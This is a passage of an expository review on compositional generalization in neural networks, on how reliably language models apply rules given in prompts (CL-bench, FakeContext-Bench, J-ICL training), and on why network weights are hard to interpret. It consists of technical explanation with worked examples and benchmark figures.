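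In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, networks must translate English sentences into their logical forms. A noun might occur only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Networks scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentences but 16–35% on new combinations.

More data and larger models did not quickly solve the problem. *-CFQ* (2020) found that additional training data kept reducing errors on a similar test with database questions, but new combinations remained difficult at every training set size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments from 2022 in which larger language models performed no better, or worse, than smaller ones after fine-tuning. In-context learning improved with model size, but smaller fine-tuned models were still more accurate. All these results predate current language models.

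In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed how a standard transformer is trained. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, used about 100,000 small tasks, each with its own rules for made-up words, a few solved examples, and new commands to interpret. Because a word's meaning changed from task to task, the network had to infer it from the examples, which is a form of in-context learning. People who took a similar test gave the answer that follows from the rules about 80% of the time. The network did about as well, after training that also included typical human errors.

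The method nearly eliminated errors on the "jump" test. But the network failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training, and on COGS sentences with new and more complex structures. Practice in giving familiar roles to new words did not teach it to build larger structures. The results therefore support neither side fully, because the network needed no built-in symbols to generalize to new words but did need training designed for that purpose.

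### What a model with fixed features can combine

Lippl and Stachenfeld developed a theory of which combinations a kernel model can handle. This simpler type of model computes fixed features of its input and learns only how to weight them, much like the lazy networks described earlier. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, and proved that the model's output for a new input must then be a sum of values for the input's components and for the combinations of those components that occurred together in training. They call this property conjunction-wise additivity.

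This is enough for some contextual rules, because the model can pair the context with each feature, as in the a/b/c task. Suppose only colour matters in context 1, where red means +1, and only shape matters in context 2, where square means −1. For a red square, which was not in the training data, the model correctly outputs 1 + 0 = 1 in context 1 and 0 − 1 = −1 in context 2. But the training data must include red things and squares in both contexts. Without red things in context 1, for example, the model would have no value for that pair.

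Transitive equivalence is impossible for these models. In this task, items belong to hidden groups, and the model must say whether two items belong to the same one. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. From A = B and B = C, it should infer A = C. With only two components, the model has no value for a new pair as such, so its output must be a sum f(first item) + g(second item). Suppose the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all new, and that outputs above a threshold t mean "same". The right answers then require

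f(A) + g(C) > t and f(D) + g(F) > t,

f(A) + g(F) < t and f(D) + g(C) < t.

Adding up the first line gives f(A) + g(C) + f(D) + g(F) > 2t, but adding up the second makes the same sum less than 2t.

Transitive ordering looks similar, but a model can generalize it to new pairs. If A ranks above B and B above C, the model can give A, B and C the values 3, 2 and 1, then compare two items by subtracting the second's value from the first's. For the new pair A and C, the result is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so A ranks higher.

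### Two ways to fail at a possible task

A model may also fail at a task that it could solve by adding up values. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one cause a memorization leak. Suppose a model learns to add two numbers, each shown as a separate symbol. During training, it assigns part of the answer to the two individual symbols and part to the particular pair. For a new pair, the second part is missing, so the answer is too close to zero. For a family of such tasks, the model gives m times the right answer, where

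m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S is the share of the representation devoted to each symbol by itself, and p is the number of symbols that occur in training with every other symbol. If S = 0.4, the two symbols take up 0.8 of the representation, and the remaining 0.2 represents the pair. With p = 1, m is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the model outputs 2 instead of 3. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. The outputs are exactly right only if S = 0.5, which leaves nothing for the pair.

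The other cause, shortcut bias, involves a correlated cue like the grass behind the cows. In the contextual task, feature 1 determines the category in context 1, and feature 2 determines it in context 2. Suppose the training data leave out all inputs for which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1:

| Feature 1 indicates | Feature 2 indicates | Right answer in context 1 | Right answer in context 2 | Used for |
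|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Category 1 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| Category 1 | Category 2 | 1 | 2 | Training |
| Category 2 | Category 2 | 2 | 2 | Training |
| Category 2 | Category 1 | 2 | 1 | Test |

The rule "1 in context 1, 2 in context 2" gives the right answer for four of the six kinds of training input and the wrong answer for both kinds of test input. A model can rely on this shortcut and memorise the exceptions. In the simulations, models got either all or none of the test inputs right, depending on how strongly their features represented pairs compared with the context alone. When the training data left out fewer combinations, the shortcut was less accurate on that data and most models learned the intended rule.

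Both problems also appeared in deep networks that Lippl and Stachenfeld trained on images of digits and objects. The networks' sums for new pairs were too close to zero, and smaller training sets made this worse. On the contextual task, accuracy was below chance when the data left out the whole group in the last row and above chance when the data left out less. The theory explains the direction of these effects but not their size in deep networks.

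Networks that change their features during training may escape some of these limits. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied networks that had to decide whether two symbols, each a list of random numbers, were the same. Four ReLU units can do this. If u and v are the sums of the numbers in each list, their combined output is

|u + v| − ρ|u − v|,

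where a positive result means "same" and ρ is a large positive number. If the symbols are identical, the second term is zero, so the answer is right for symbols the network has never seen. Different symbols give a negative result with probability (2/π)·arctan(ρ), which is 94% for ρ = 10 and over 99% for ρ = 100.

Networks with rich learning found solutions of this kind from relatively few symbols. Lazy networks needed many more, and the number grew with the length of the lists. Results about fixed features therefore can't be assumed to hold for all networks. However, these findings don't show that rich networks can learn transitive equivalence, where the groups are arbitrary and their items need not look alike.

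### More tasks and larger models

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) presents the strongest evidence that networks without any special design can learn to combine parts. In its main experiment, each task is a small network whose weights are a weighted sum of a few matrices, or modules, from a fixed set. An ordinary ReLU network receives an input and a description of the task (the context variable), and must produce the small network's output. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32, so training on every combination soon becomes impractical.

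The networks did better on new combinations when they were larger and when they trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and 3 per task, large enough networks explained 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs for new tasks, even when the task description consisted only of solved examples. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules, not the number of combinations. The proof does not show that training will find such a network.

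Success also depended on which combinations the training data contained. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. If modules 1 to 8 never occur with modules 9 to 16, the data don't determine how a combination of the two groups should behave. Performance didn't suffer when some modules were much more common than others, but it fell when some modules were rare.

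Other experiments suggest that variety in training data matters more than quantity. Uselis et al. (2025) varied the two separately for image models in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* and found that seeing more kinds of combinations helped, while more data alone did not. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the possible commands from either a larger or a smaller vocabulary and was tested on the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on only 29% with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns.

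In networks that handled new combinations, Redhardt and colleagues could identify the active modules from the activations with a linear probe. The probe's accuracy closely tracked performance on new tasks. In networks that failed, the later layers had partly lost this information, even when the input listed the modules directly. The same relationship appeared, less strongly, in four image generators asked for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes. These are correlations, but they suggest that successful networks separate a task into its parts, much as a symbol system would, without being designed to.

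### Long training and facts in new roles

Some rules require a network to combine facts stored in its weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on invented facts. In the composition task, a network has to combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing down the intermediate step. The training data included all the individual facts, but only some of the conclusions that follow from them. For 5% of the facts, it included no conclusions.

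In training, 5% of the facts appeared only individually, while the other 95% were also used in conclusions. The transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy was then at most 9.2% on new conclusions from the 95%. With about 50 times as much training, this accuracy became almost perfect, a delayed improvement called grokking. Accuracy on conclusions from the 5% stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

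In a second task, the transformer compared two people's ages or other attributes. It again improved only after long training, but this time the rule also worked for facts that had never appeared in a comparison.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network stores its facts. In composition, the lower layers look up Barack's wife, and the upper layers then look up her year of birth. The upper layers can't use what the lower layers store, so they need their own copy of the second fact. The network learns this copy only if the fact was used as a second step during training. In a comparison, the lower layers look up both ages together, so one copy of each fact is enough. They supported this account by replacing activations and observing the effect on the answer. Letting different layers share weights also improved composition with the 5% of facts.

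A fact may therefore have to appear in training in the role that the new combination requires. The problem with "jump" in SCAN is similar.

The same account explains why the network eventually stops memorising. In one experiment, the training data contained 40,000 individual facts and about 274,000 conclusions, so memorising everything would mean storing about 314,000 items. The two-step method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, and training that penalises large weights favours the method that stores less. Consistent with this, a higher ratio of conclusions to facts made the network generalise sooner. At a ratio of 18, it got 96.7% of the new conclusions right before it had fully fitted the training data.

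*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions the link between grokking and the two-step method. Transformers that share weights between layers followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking. Grokking mainly brought memorised facts into that existing path. Some networks grokked without using the expected circuit, and others had the circuit without grokking. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not reliable evidence that a network has acquired a particular mechanism.

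### Right and wrong inferences from one mechanism

A network can also extend a pattern too readily. If a language model learns during fine-tuning that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris, it may infer that Raul speaks French. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models make similar inferences when the link is arbitrary. If the people in Paris also program in Java, the model may infer that Raul does too. Both are examples of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from training that are not in the prompt.

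Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on made-up people. Each person had a first attribute, such as a city, but only 20% had the associated second attribute, such as a language. The researchers then ranked ten candidate answers by the probability each model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the expected answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. For four kinds of arbitrary pairs, the average ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Seventeen of these 20 averages were better than 2, the average expected from guessing among the five possible second attributes. So the models usually learned the arbitrary links, but less reliably than the real ones, which matched what they had learned before fine-tuning.

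Whether a network makes such inferences can depend on how its weights are arranged. An attention head uses one matrix to compute values and another to write its results to the residual stream. Multiplying the two gives a single matrix that can do the same job. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer model in both forms. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing attributes.

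A small example shows why. Let the rows of a matrix stand for Alice and Raul, and the columns for living in Paris and speaking French. Training sets three entries to 1 and leaves the last one, x, open:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Training a single matrix favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. For this table, the sum is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the model infers nothing about Raul. Training two matrices favours a small nuclear norm, which is lower when the rows follow a common pattern. The square of this norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, which falls from 5 at x = 0 to its minimum of 4 at x = 1, so the model infers that Raul speaks French.

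This calculation does not depend on whether living in Paris causes people to speak French. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the simplified model with two matrices makes the inference however few people have both attributes, as long as some do for each link. The proof does not cover full language models, which have many layers and extensive earlier training. Still, it shows that two models with the same capacity and training accuracy can make completely different inferences.

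### Longer inputs

Inputs longer than those in training are a separate problem, because a network that has seen every symbol in every role may still never have had to track that many symbols. He and Wu (2027) report in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* that a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was at chance by length 50. Transformers and LSTMs, a type of gated recurrent network, also failed on simple tasks such as duplicating a string when trained on lengths up to 40 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500.

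He and Wu attribute this to the information that determines a network's actions. One way to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position number. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, position 41 is new, and the data doesn't determine what the network should do there. Another way is to move a counter up for each incoming symbol and down for each answer, and to look up the symbol that arrived when the counter last had its current value. This method uses only whether two counter values match, not the values themselves. Only eight different situations can arise, and all of them occur in strings of length 2.

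Their theorem generalizes the example. If a network's decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count, another network could give the same outputs on all training inputs but a different output on some longer one, as in the "quus" problem. If decisions depend only on matches and a fixed set of symbols and internal states, training inputs up to some finite length are enough to determine the rule for every input that fits in memory.

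He and Wu built a memory that works this way out of rings of units that turn together. Rings with 3 and 4 positions return to the same combination only after 12 steps. With rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, 28 units can distinguish 2,310 moments. A small network learned to control the memory without seeing the rings' positions. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it solved five tasks that no LSTM or transformer had solved, including binary addition. Another version, trained on strings of at most five symbols, reversed a string of a million symbols without error after He and Wu enlarged its rings. Beyond the rings' capacity, it confused moments that had the same combination of positions, and its accuracy fell as the theory predicts, to 75% on random binary strings twice as long as the capacity.

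This result owes much to the design of the network's memory. The experiment shows that a network can extend a rule far beyond its training lengths if the network depends only on matches, but not that ordinary training would produce such a network. The result is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn expected than are those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks had no such built-in structure. The theory also suggests a way to test a network using only short inputs, by adding the same number to every position and seeing whether the answers change. If they do, the network depends on the positions themselves, and its training does not determine what it will do on longer inputs.

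## How reliably do language models apply rules given in the prompt?

The networks that reversed strings or carried out SCAN commands learned their rules in training. With a language model, people more often write the rule into the prompt, such as telling a customer service system to offer refunds only within 30 days of purchase. The model then has to follow a rule it may never have seen in training. One right answer shows that it can apply the rule, but a shop would want to know that it will apply the rule correctly for every customer.

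### Being right every time

A model applies a rule reliably if it gives the right answer on repeated tries, even when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect how the rule applies, such as rewording the request. Answers can differ between tries because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

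A model's high accuracy on single answers doesn't show how often it gets every answer right in a group of similar questions. Suppose a model gives 16 answers per group, and 97% of all its answers are right. The table shows three ways the errors could be distributed.

| Where the errors are | Right on single tries | Groups with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere: each answer has a 97% chance of being right | 97% | 61% |
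| In 15% of groups, where each answer has an 80% chance | 97% | 85% |
| In 3% of groups, where every answer is wrong | 97% | 97% |

If each answer independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers in a row is 61% (0.97¹⁶). If the errors all fall in 15% of the groups, the answers in the other 85% are always right. Answers in the groups with errors are then right 80% of the time, so each of those groups has only a 3% chance (0.8¹⁶) of 16 right answers in a row.

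*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score. The test has 544 simple questions about text and images, in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group share the same logic but differ in wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but on average they earned credit for only 85.8% of the groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

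The top five models all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so none of them got any question wrong every time. The results look most like the middle case in the table, in which a model is consistent on most groups and inconsistent on a minority. If so, asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove many of the errors. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each try would get a majority of five answers right about 94% of the time.

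These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the top models' single-try scores. Depending on how their errors were distributed, people with that average could be right every time on anywhere from 21% to 91% of the groups.

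Most of the errors also had little to do with rules. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The main types of error were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of the wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model can understand this rule and still fail because it misreads a letter's colour. Only 21 of the 136 groups belong to the two categories closest to following a rule from the prompt. Eight involve manipulating symbols regardless of their meaning, and 13 involve obeying instructions that go against the model's usual way of answering.

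### Unfamiliar rule systems

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CL-bench, from 500 long texts that contain new information, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of an invented programming language or the manual for a new product. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks based on these texts, and spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so knowledge from training was rarely enough by itself.

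In one task, a user wants an urgent drone delivery of dangerous goods in gusting winds, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't appear in the documentation in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the function and proposed a safer plan. But the plan left out the request for airspace clearance, which the documentation requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the task's four criteria, so it counted as a failure.

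All of CL-bench works this way. Each task has a list of yes/no criteria, 16.6 on average, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets every one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by some of the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested. A separate column covers the 566 tasks about rule systems such as games, programming languages, regulations and technical standards.

| Model | All tasks | Rule systems |
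|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| Average of all ten | 17.2% | 17.3% |

The type of rule made a large difference. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved fewer than 15% of those about new mathematical systems. On average, models solved about 12% of the tasks that required them to work out a law from data or act in a simulated environment, a lower rate than on the rule-system tasks.

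All-or-nothing scoring makes these figures look worse than a score for each criterion would. A solve rate can't be converted into a success rate for individual criteria, because failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. If failures were independent and equally likely for every criterion, a model would need about a 92% chance of meeting each of 16.6 criteria to solve 23.7% of the tasks. Wizwand's results page *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* lists a system based on GPT-5-mini that met 63.4% of the criteria and solved 26% of the tasks. With independent failures, it would have solved fewer than one task in a thousand. All the solve rates on that page are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of only about 50 tasks.

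The strict scoring is fairer for some criteria than for others. A delivery plan without airspace clearance is useless even if the rest of it is good, but an answer with the right content and the wrong layout may still help the user. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 35.3% had formatting errors, 55.3% ignored something in the text and 61.5% misapplied something in it. Many had more than one of these problems. The stronger models tended to ignore less of the text, but all ten models misapplied it at about the same rate.

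Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in grading. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with more than 90% of its judgements on a sample of 100 answers. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria an answer meets, it will fail about 15% of perfect answers.

Dou and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and the models they tested are several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so 23.7% does not measure what the best models can do now. But newer models are not always better at this. GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.1, partly because it violated constraints stated in the text and failed to follow long chains of cause and effect.

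Writing out the rules helps a little. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model set each other tasks about a text, grade the answers and turn the failures into a short list of rules and procedures. Adding this list to the prompt raised the share of CL-bench tasks that GPT-5.1 solved from 21.1% to 25.8%. The small gain suggests that finding the rules in a long text is only part of the difficulty, although some of the lists may have been incomplete or wrong.

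A model can also be better than others at learning a rule but worse at applying it. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends this kind of test to images and other material, with 3,443 tasks. Among six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B was best at picking up new knowledge, while Qwen3.5-Plus was best at applying new information. The highest overall score was only 0.2847.

### Long prompts and irrelevant text

A model that can apply a rule may still miss it in a long prompt. On CL-bench, the models that Dou and colleagues examined solved fewer tasks as the input grew longer, whether they used a lot of reasoning or a little. Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most, by more than 20% between the shortest and longest inputs.

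Length may not be the only cause of this decline, because longer texts can also contain more complicated rules. For example, the tasks about discovering laws from data had both the longest inputs on average and the lowest solve rates. A cleaner test would keep the rule and the question fixed and add only irrelevant text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came close to this in 2025 when they put filler between the items of a list, but they used fairly small models. Their result and the older observation that models overlook the middle of long prompts are now weak evidence about the best current systems.

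Recent models have improved quickly on long inputs. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, gives results from the SuperCLUE benchmark. On very long prompts, Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.86, up from 47.87 for its preview version, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 77.80, up from 44.38. Hy4 scored only 50.00 on following precise instructions, though this was the best result among the Chinese models. The two scales measure different things, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently handle very long texts well and still often fail to do exactly what a prompt requires.

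Irrelevant text can bury a rule. A more difficult kind of distraction is a rule that is clear, consistent and wrong for the question.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Some CL-bench texts change real historical events or scientific definitions, so the model has to follow the text even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the prompt contains a false rule and the right answer comes from ordinary knowledge. A model can't succeed at both by always following the prompt or always relying on its training. It has to judge whether the rule in the prompt applies, and that judgement is the context variable.

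The test, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories from seven fields, including physics, history and statistics. Li and colleagues adapted 200 of the theories from pseudoscience on the internet and made up the other 500 in the same style. In one example, a user presents a personal theory of mechanics. Every moving object has a "motion force", which is "its actual average net force" and equals its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time:

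F = M·v_final / t

The prompt then gives three solved examples consistent with this formula. Next, it describes a real object with a mass of 4 kg whose velocity changes from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds, and asks for its actual average net force. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. In standard physics, force depends on the change in velocity, so the right answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

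The prompts never state that the rule is false or tell the model to ignore it. They only contain cues that it may not apply, for example that it is one person's theory or an unsupported revision. Li and colleagues classify each response as a reality answer (8 in the example), a context answer (24) or neither. The Reality Rate is the share of reality answers among the responses that give one of the two:

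Reality Rate = reality answers / (reality answers + context answers)

Leaving out the other responses keeps unrelated mistakes from counting as obedience to the false rule. These were the results for six leading models:

| Model | Reality answers | Context answers | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 42.39% |
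| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 13.56% |

Most of these models followed the false rule more than half the time. They had probably learned the correct rules, since these come from school and undergraduate textbooks.

Li and colleagues also tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to act as assistants. In the Qwen3 family, as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, accuracy on ICLEval, a general test of in-context learning, rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. Li and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse, but the evidence for a trend is thin because the drop appears only at the largest size. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights scored 27.66% and 27.51%, almost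 the same as the smallest model. Still, the largest model was much better than the smallest at learning rules from a prompt, but no better at judging whether to use them.

### Is following the examples a mistake?

Answering 24 may reflect a sensible reading of the prompt. Solved examples followed by an unsolved one normally mean that the same method applies. The user also defined motion force as the "actual average net force", which is the quantity requested. A person who found this prompt in a puzzle book would probably answer 24 too.

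But the question is about a real object, and the user presents the theory as a claim about the world. An engineer who relied on the answer would get the force wrong by a factor of three. The most helpful response would probably give both numbers and explain that the formula is wrong.

FakeContext-Bench has no category for a response that gives both the context answer and the reality answer. The scoring program looks for the model's conclusion near the end, and if both numbers appear there too, it takes the later one. "The actual force is 8 N, although your formula gives 24" would therefore count as a context answer. Li and colleagues had people check 100 responses that contained both numbers. The program's labels matched theirs for all 43 responses they judged to be context answers, but for only 47 of the 54 they judged to be reality answers. So the scoring slightly understates how often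 models reject the false rule, though not by enough to explain the low scores.

Li and colleagues also tested what makes the models follow the rule by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the change in the Reality Rate of the Qwen3 base models. Removing the user's statement of the theory raised it by 7.53 percentage points on average, removing the solved examples raised it by 29.83 points, and removing both raised it by 43.82 points. The examples therefore matter much more than the user's claim, which distinguishes the problem from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes. The result also fits the more charitable reading, since base models learn to continue patterns in text and three consistent examples are a strong pattern. Even with both parts removed, the Reality Rate was only around 70%, so some of the context answers are ordinary mistakes that the models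 make without a misleading prompt.

A low Reality Rate can thus mean that a model can't determine whether a rule applies, or that it interpreted the prompt as a request to apply the rule anyway. Questions that specified which rule to use, with a phrase such as "according to standard physics", would separate these explanations. Whichever is right, the large differences between models matter in practice, because one model would correct a user who sincerely believes a false theory, while another would confirm the user's belief.

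### Looking for the effect inside the model

Li and colleagues tried to find the units in Qwen3-4B that carry the influence of the false examples. They ran the model on prompts with and without the examples and searched its last 12 layers for units that met two main conditions. The examples had to make the unit more active, and the unit's output had to directly favour the context answer. They used 486 of the theories to choose the units and another 209 to test them.

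In the test, they ran the model on the full prompt but replaced the activations of the chosen units with those from the prompt without examples. This moved the model slightly towards the reality answer. A language model gives each possible next token a score, which the softmax turns into a probability. Replacing the top 5, 20 and 50 units raised the reality answer's score relative to the context answer's by 0.024, 0.047 and 0.069. Replacing randomly chosen sets of similar units changed this difference by 0.02 or less in either direction.

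An increase of 0.069 multiplies the odds of the reality answer against the context answer by e^0.069, or about 1.07. A 25% chance of the reality answer would rise to about 26%. Removing the examples from the prompt had a far larger effect, so most of their influence must reach the answer by other routes. By comparison, changing the binding labels in LLaMA-30B reversed almost all of its answers. The experiment also tested only for units that favour the context answer late in the computation, and not for a signal that represents whether the rule applies, which a model would need to solve the problem properly.

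### Training models to judge whether a rule applies

Training can make models better at learning from examples but also more likely to follow false ones. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks, each with solved examples in the prompt. Symbol tuning replaces meaningful labels in the examples with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on the examples to work out the task. Both methods raised ICLEval scores for all four models tested but also lowered the Reality Rate, in some cases drastically.

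Li and colleagues propose a third method, Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), which includes training prompts whose examples the model should not follow. In one pair, the model must count how often a letter occurs in a sentence. One prompt has correct examples. In the other, the answer in every example is too high by 1, and according to the text, adding 1 is a private proposal that has not replaced the standard rule. Both prompts end with the same question, and the right answer is 6 in both. Other pairs present the same question with two different false rules, or with one false rule worded in two ways. The model trains only on the final answer, without a label for whether the rule is valid.

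The table gives the Reality Rates on FakeContext-Bench, which was not part of the training data.

| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66% | 22.89% | 26.40% | 27.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51% | 24.26% | 9.77% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12% | 22.32% | 8.30% | 36.87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.50% | 4.28% | 20.25% | 43.33% |

J-ICL helped three of the four models, but not the smallest. It also gave every model its highest ICLEval score, on average 5.84 percentage points above the untrained version. A model could get both letter-counting prompts right by ignoring the examples and just counting, but the higher ICLEval scores show that the models had not stopped learning from examples in general.

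The misleading examples in the training data account for the improvement. When Li and colleagues left them out of J-ICL for Qwen3-8B, the model's Reality Rate fell to 17.25%, well below its starting value. Presenting the prompts in matched pairs mattered less, since the same prompts in random order still produced a rate of 32.66%. Like pictures of cows on sand, the misleading examples rule out a shortcut. In ordinary training for in-context learning, the examples in the prompt are always valid, so "follow the examples" fits the data as well as "follow the examples if they apply".

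The models could still have learned a shortcut, such as rejecting any rule that the prompt calls private. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each question, one with a "private" rule and one with an "official" rule, and stated in both that the rule applied. Qwen3-8B with J-ICL gave the same answer in 96.77% of the pairs, so the label by itself had little influence. The wording of the statements about where the rule applied did matter somewhat. J-ICL raised this model's Reality Rate by 6.44 points with the original wording, but by only 3.21 points with very different wording. After the training, all four models still gave context answers more often than reality answers.

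## Why do a network's weights not read like rules?

Tests of behaviour cover only some of the prompts a model could receive, but its weights determine its response to all of them. In principle, someone could work out from the weights whether a model learned "follow the examples if they apply" or a rule about certain wordings. But weights rarely look like rules, even in networks small enough to print on one page. The four-unit network for the a/b/c task shows several of the reasons.

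### One function, many sets of weights

The four-unit network is easy to read because each unit has a weight on either a or b, never on both. Suppose the network receives u = a + b and v = a − b instead. Since a = 0.5u + 0.5v and b = 0.5u − 0.5v, the units become:

- h1 = ReLU(0.5u + 0.5v − 2c)
- h2 = ReLU(−0.5u − 0.5v − 2c)
- h3 = ReLU(0.5u − 0.5v − 2 + 2c)
- h4 = ReLU(−0.5u + 0.5v − 2 + 2c)

The output is still h1 − h2 + h3 − h4. For a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, u is 0.5 and v is 1.1. In context 0, h1 is 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.8 and the other units are zero, so the output is 0.8 as before. The function is the same, but no weight now applies to a or b alone. The weights on u and v are all the same size, and only their signs distinguish the units for a from the units for b.

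Anyone who knows how u and v relate to a and b can undo this change. But in a deep network, each layer gets its inputs from the layer before, in coordinates that nobody chose.

Rescaling weights can also leave the network's function unchanged. ReLU(2n) equals 2·ReLU(n), so doubling a unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights has no effect. In an attention head, doubling all the queries and halving all the keys gives the same scores. The size of a single weight therefore means little by itself.

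Training can also lead to different computations for the same task, as it did in the rich and lazy networks. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks and found that networks that perform equally well can differ greatly internally. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and found that small changes to the training settings or starting weights can lead to a different algorithm, or to several running in parallel. A researcher who has worked out how one network does a task may therefore have to start again with another network trained on the same task.

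### When does a weight matter?

Even in the readable version, a weight's effect depends on the context and the input. For example, raising the weight on b from 1 to 1.5 in h3 = ReLU(b − 2 + 2c) changes the output only when c = 1 and b is positive. In context 0, the total is 1.5b − 2, which is at most −0.5, so the unit still outputs zero. In context 1, b = 0.4 now gives 0.6 instead of 0.4, but b = −0.4 gives the same output as before because h4 handles negative values.

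So whether a weight matters also depends on context. For the four-unit network, one line is enough to describe when it does. In a deeper network, whether a unit is active depends on the units in the layer before, which depend on the layer before that, and a description of what one weight does has to include all of these conditions. This dependence on context also lets fixed weights follow a contextual rule, so designers can't simply remove it.

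### Units that respond to several things

Instead of reading weights, a researcher could name each unit after what activates it. This works badly when a unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, like the unit that responded to a skin lesion in some photographs and to a coloured patch in others.

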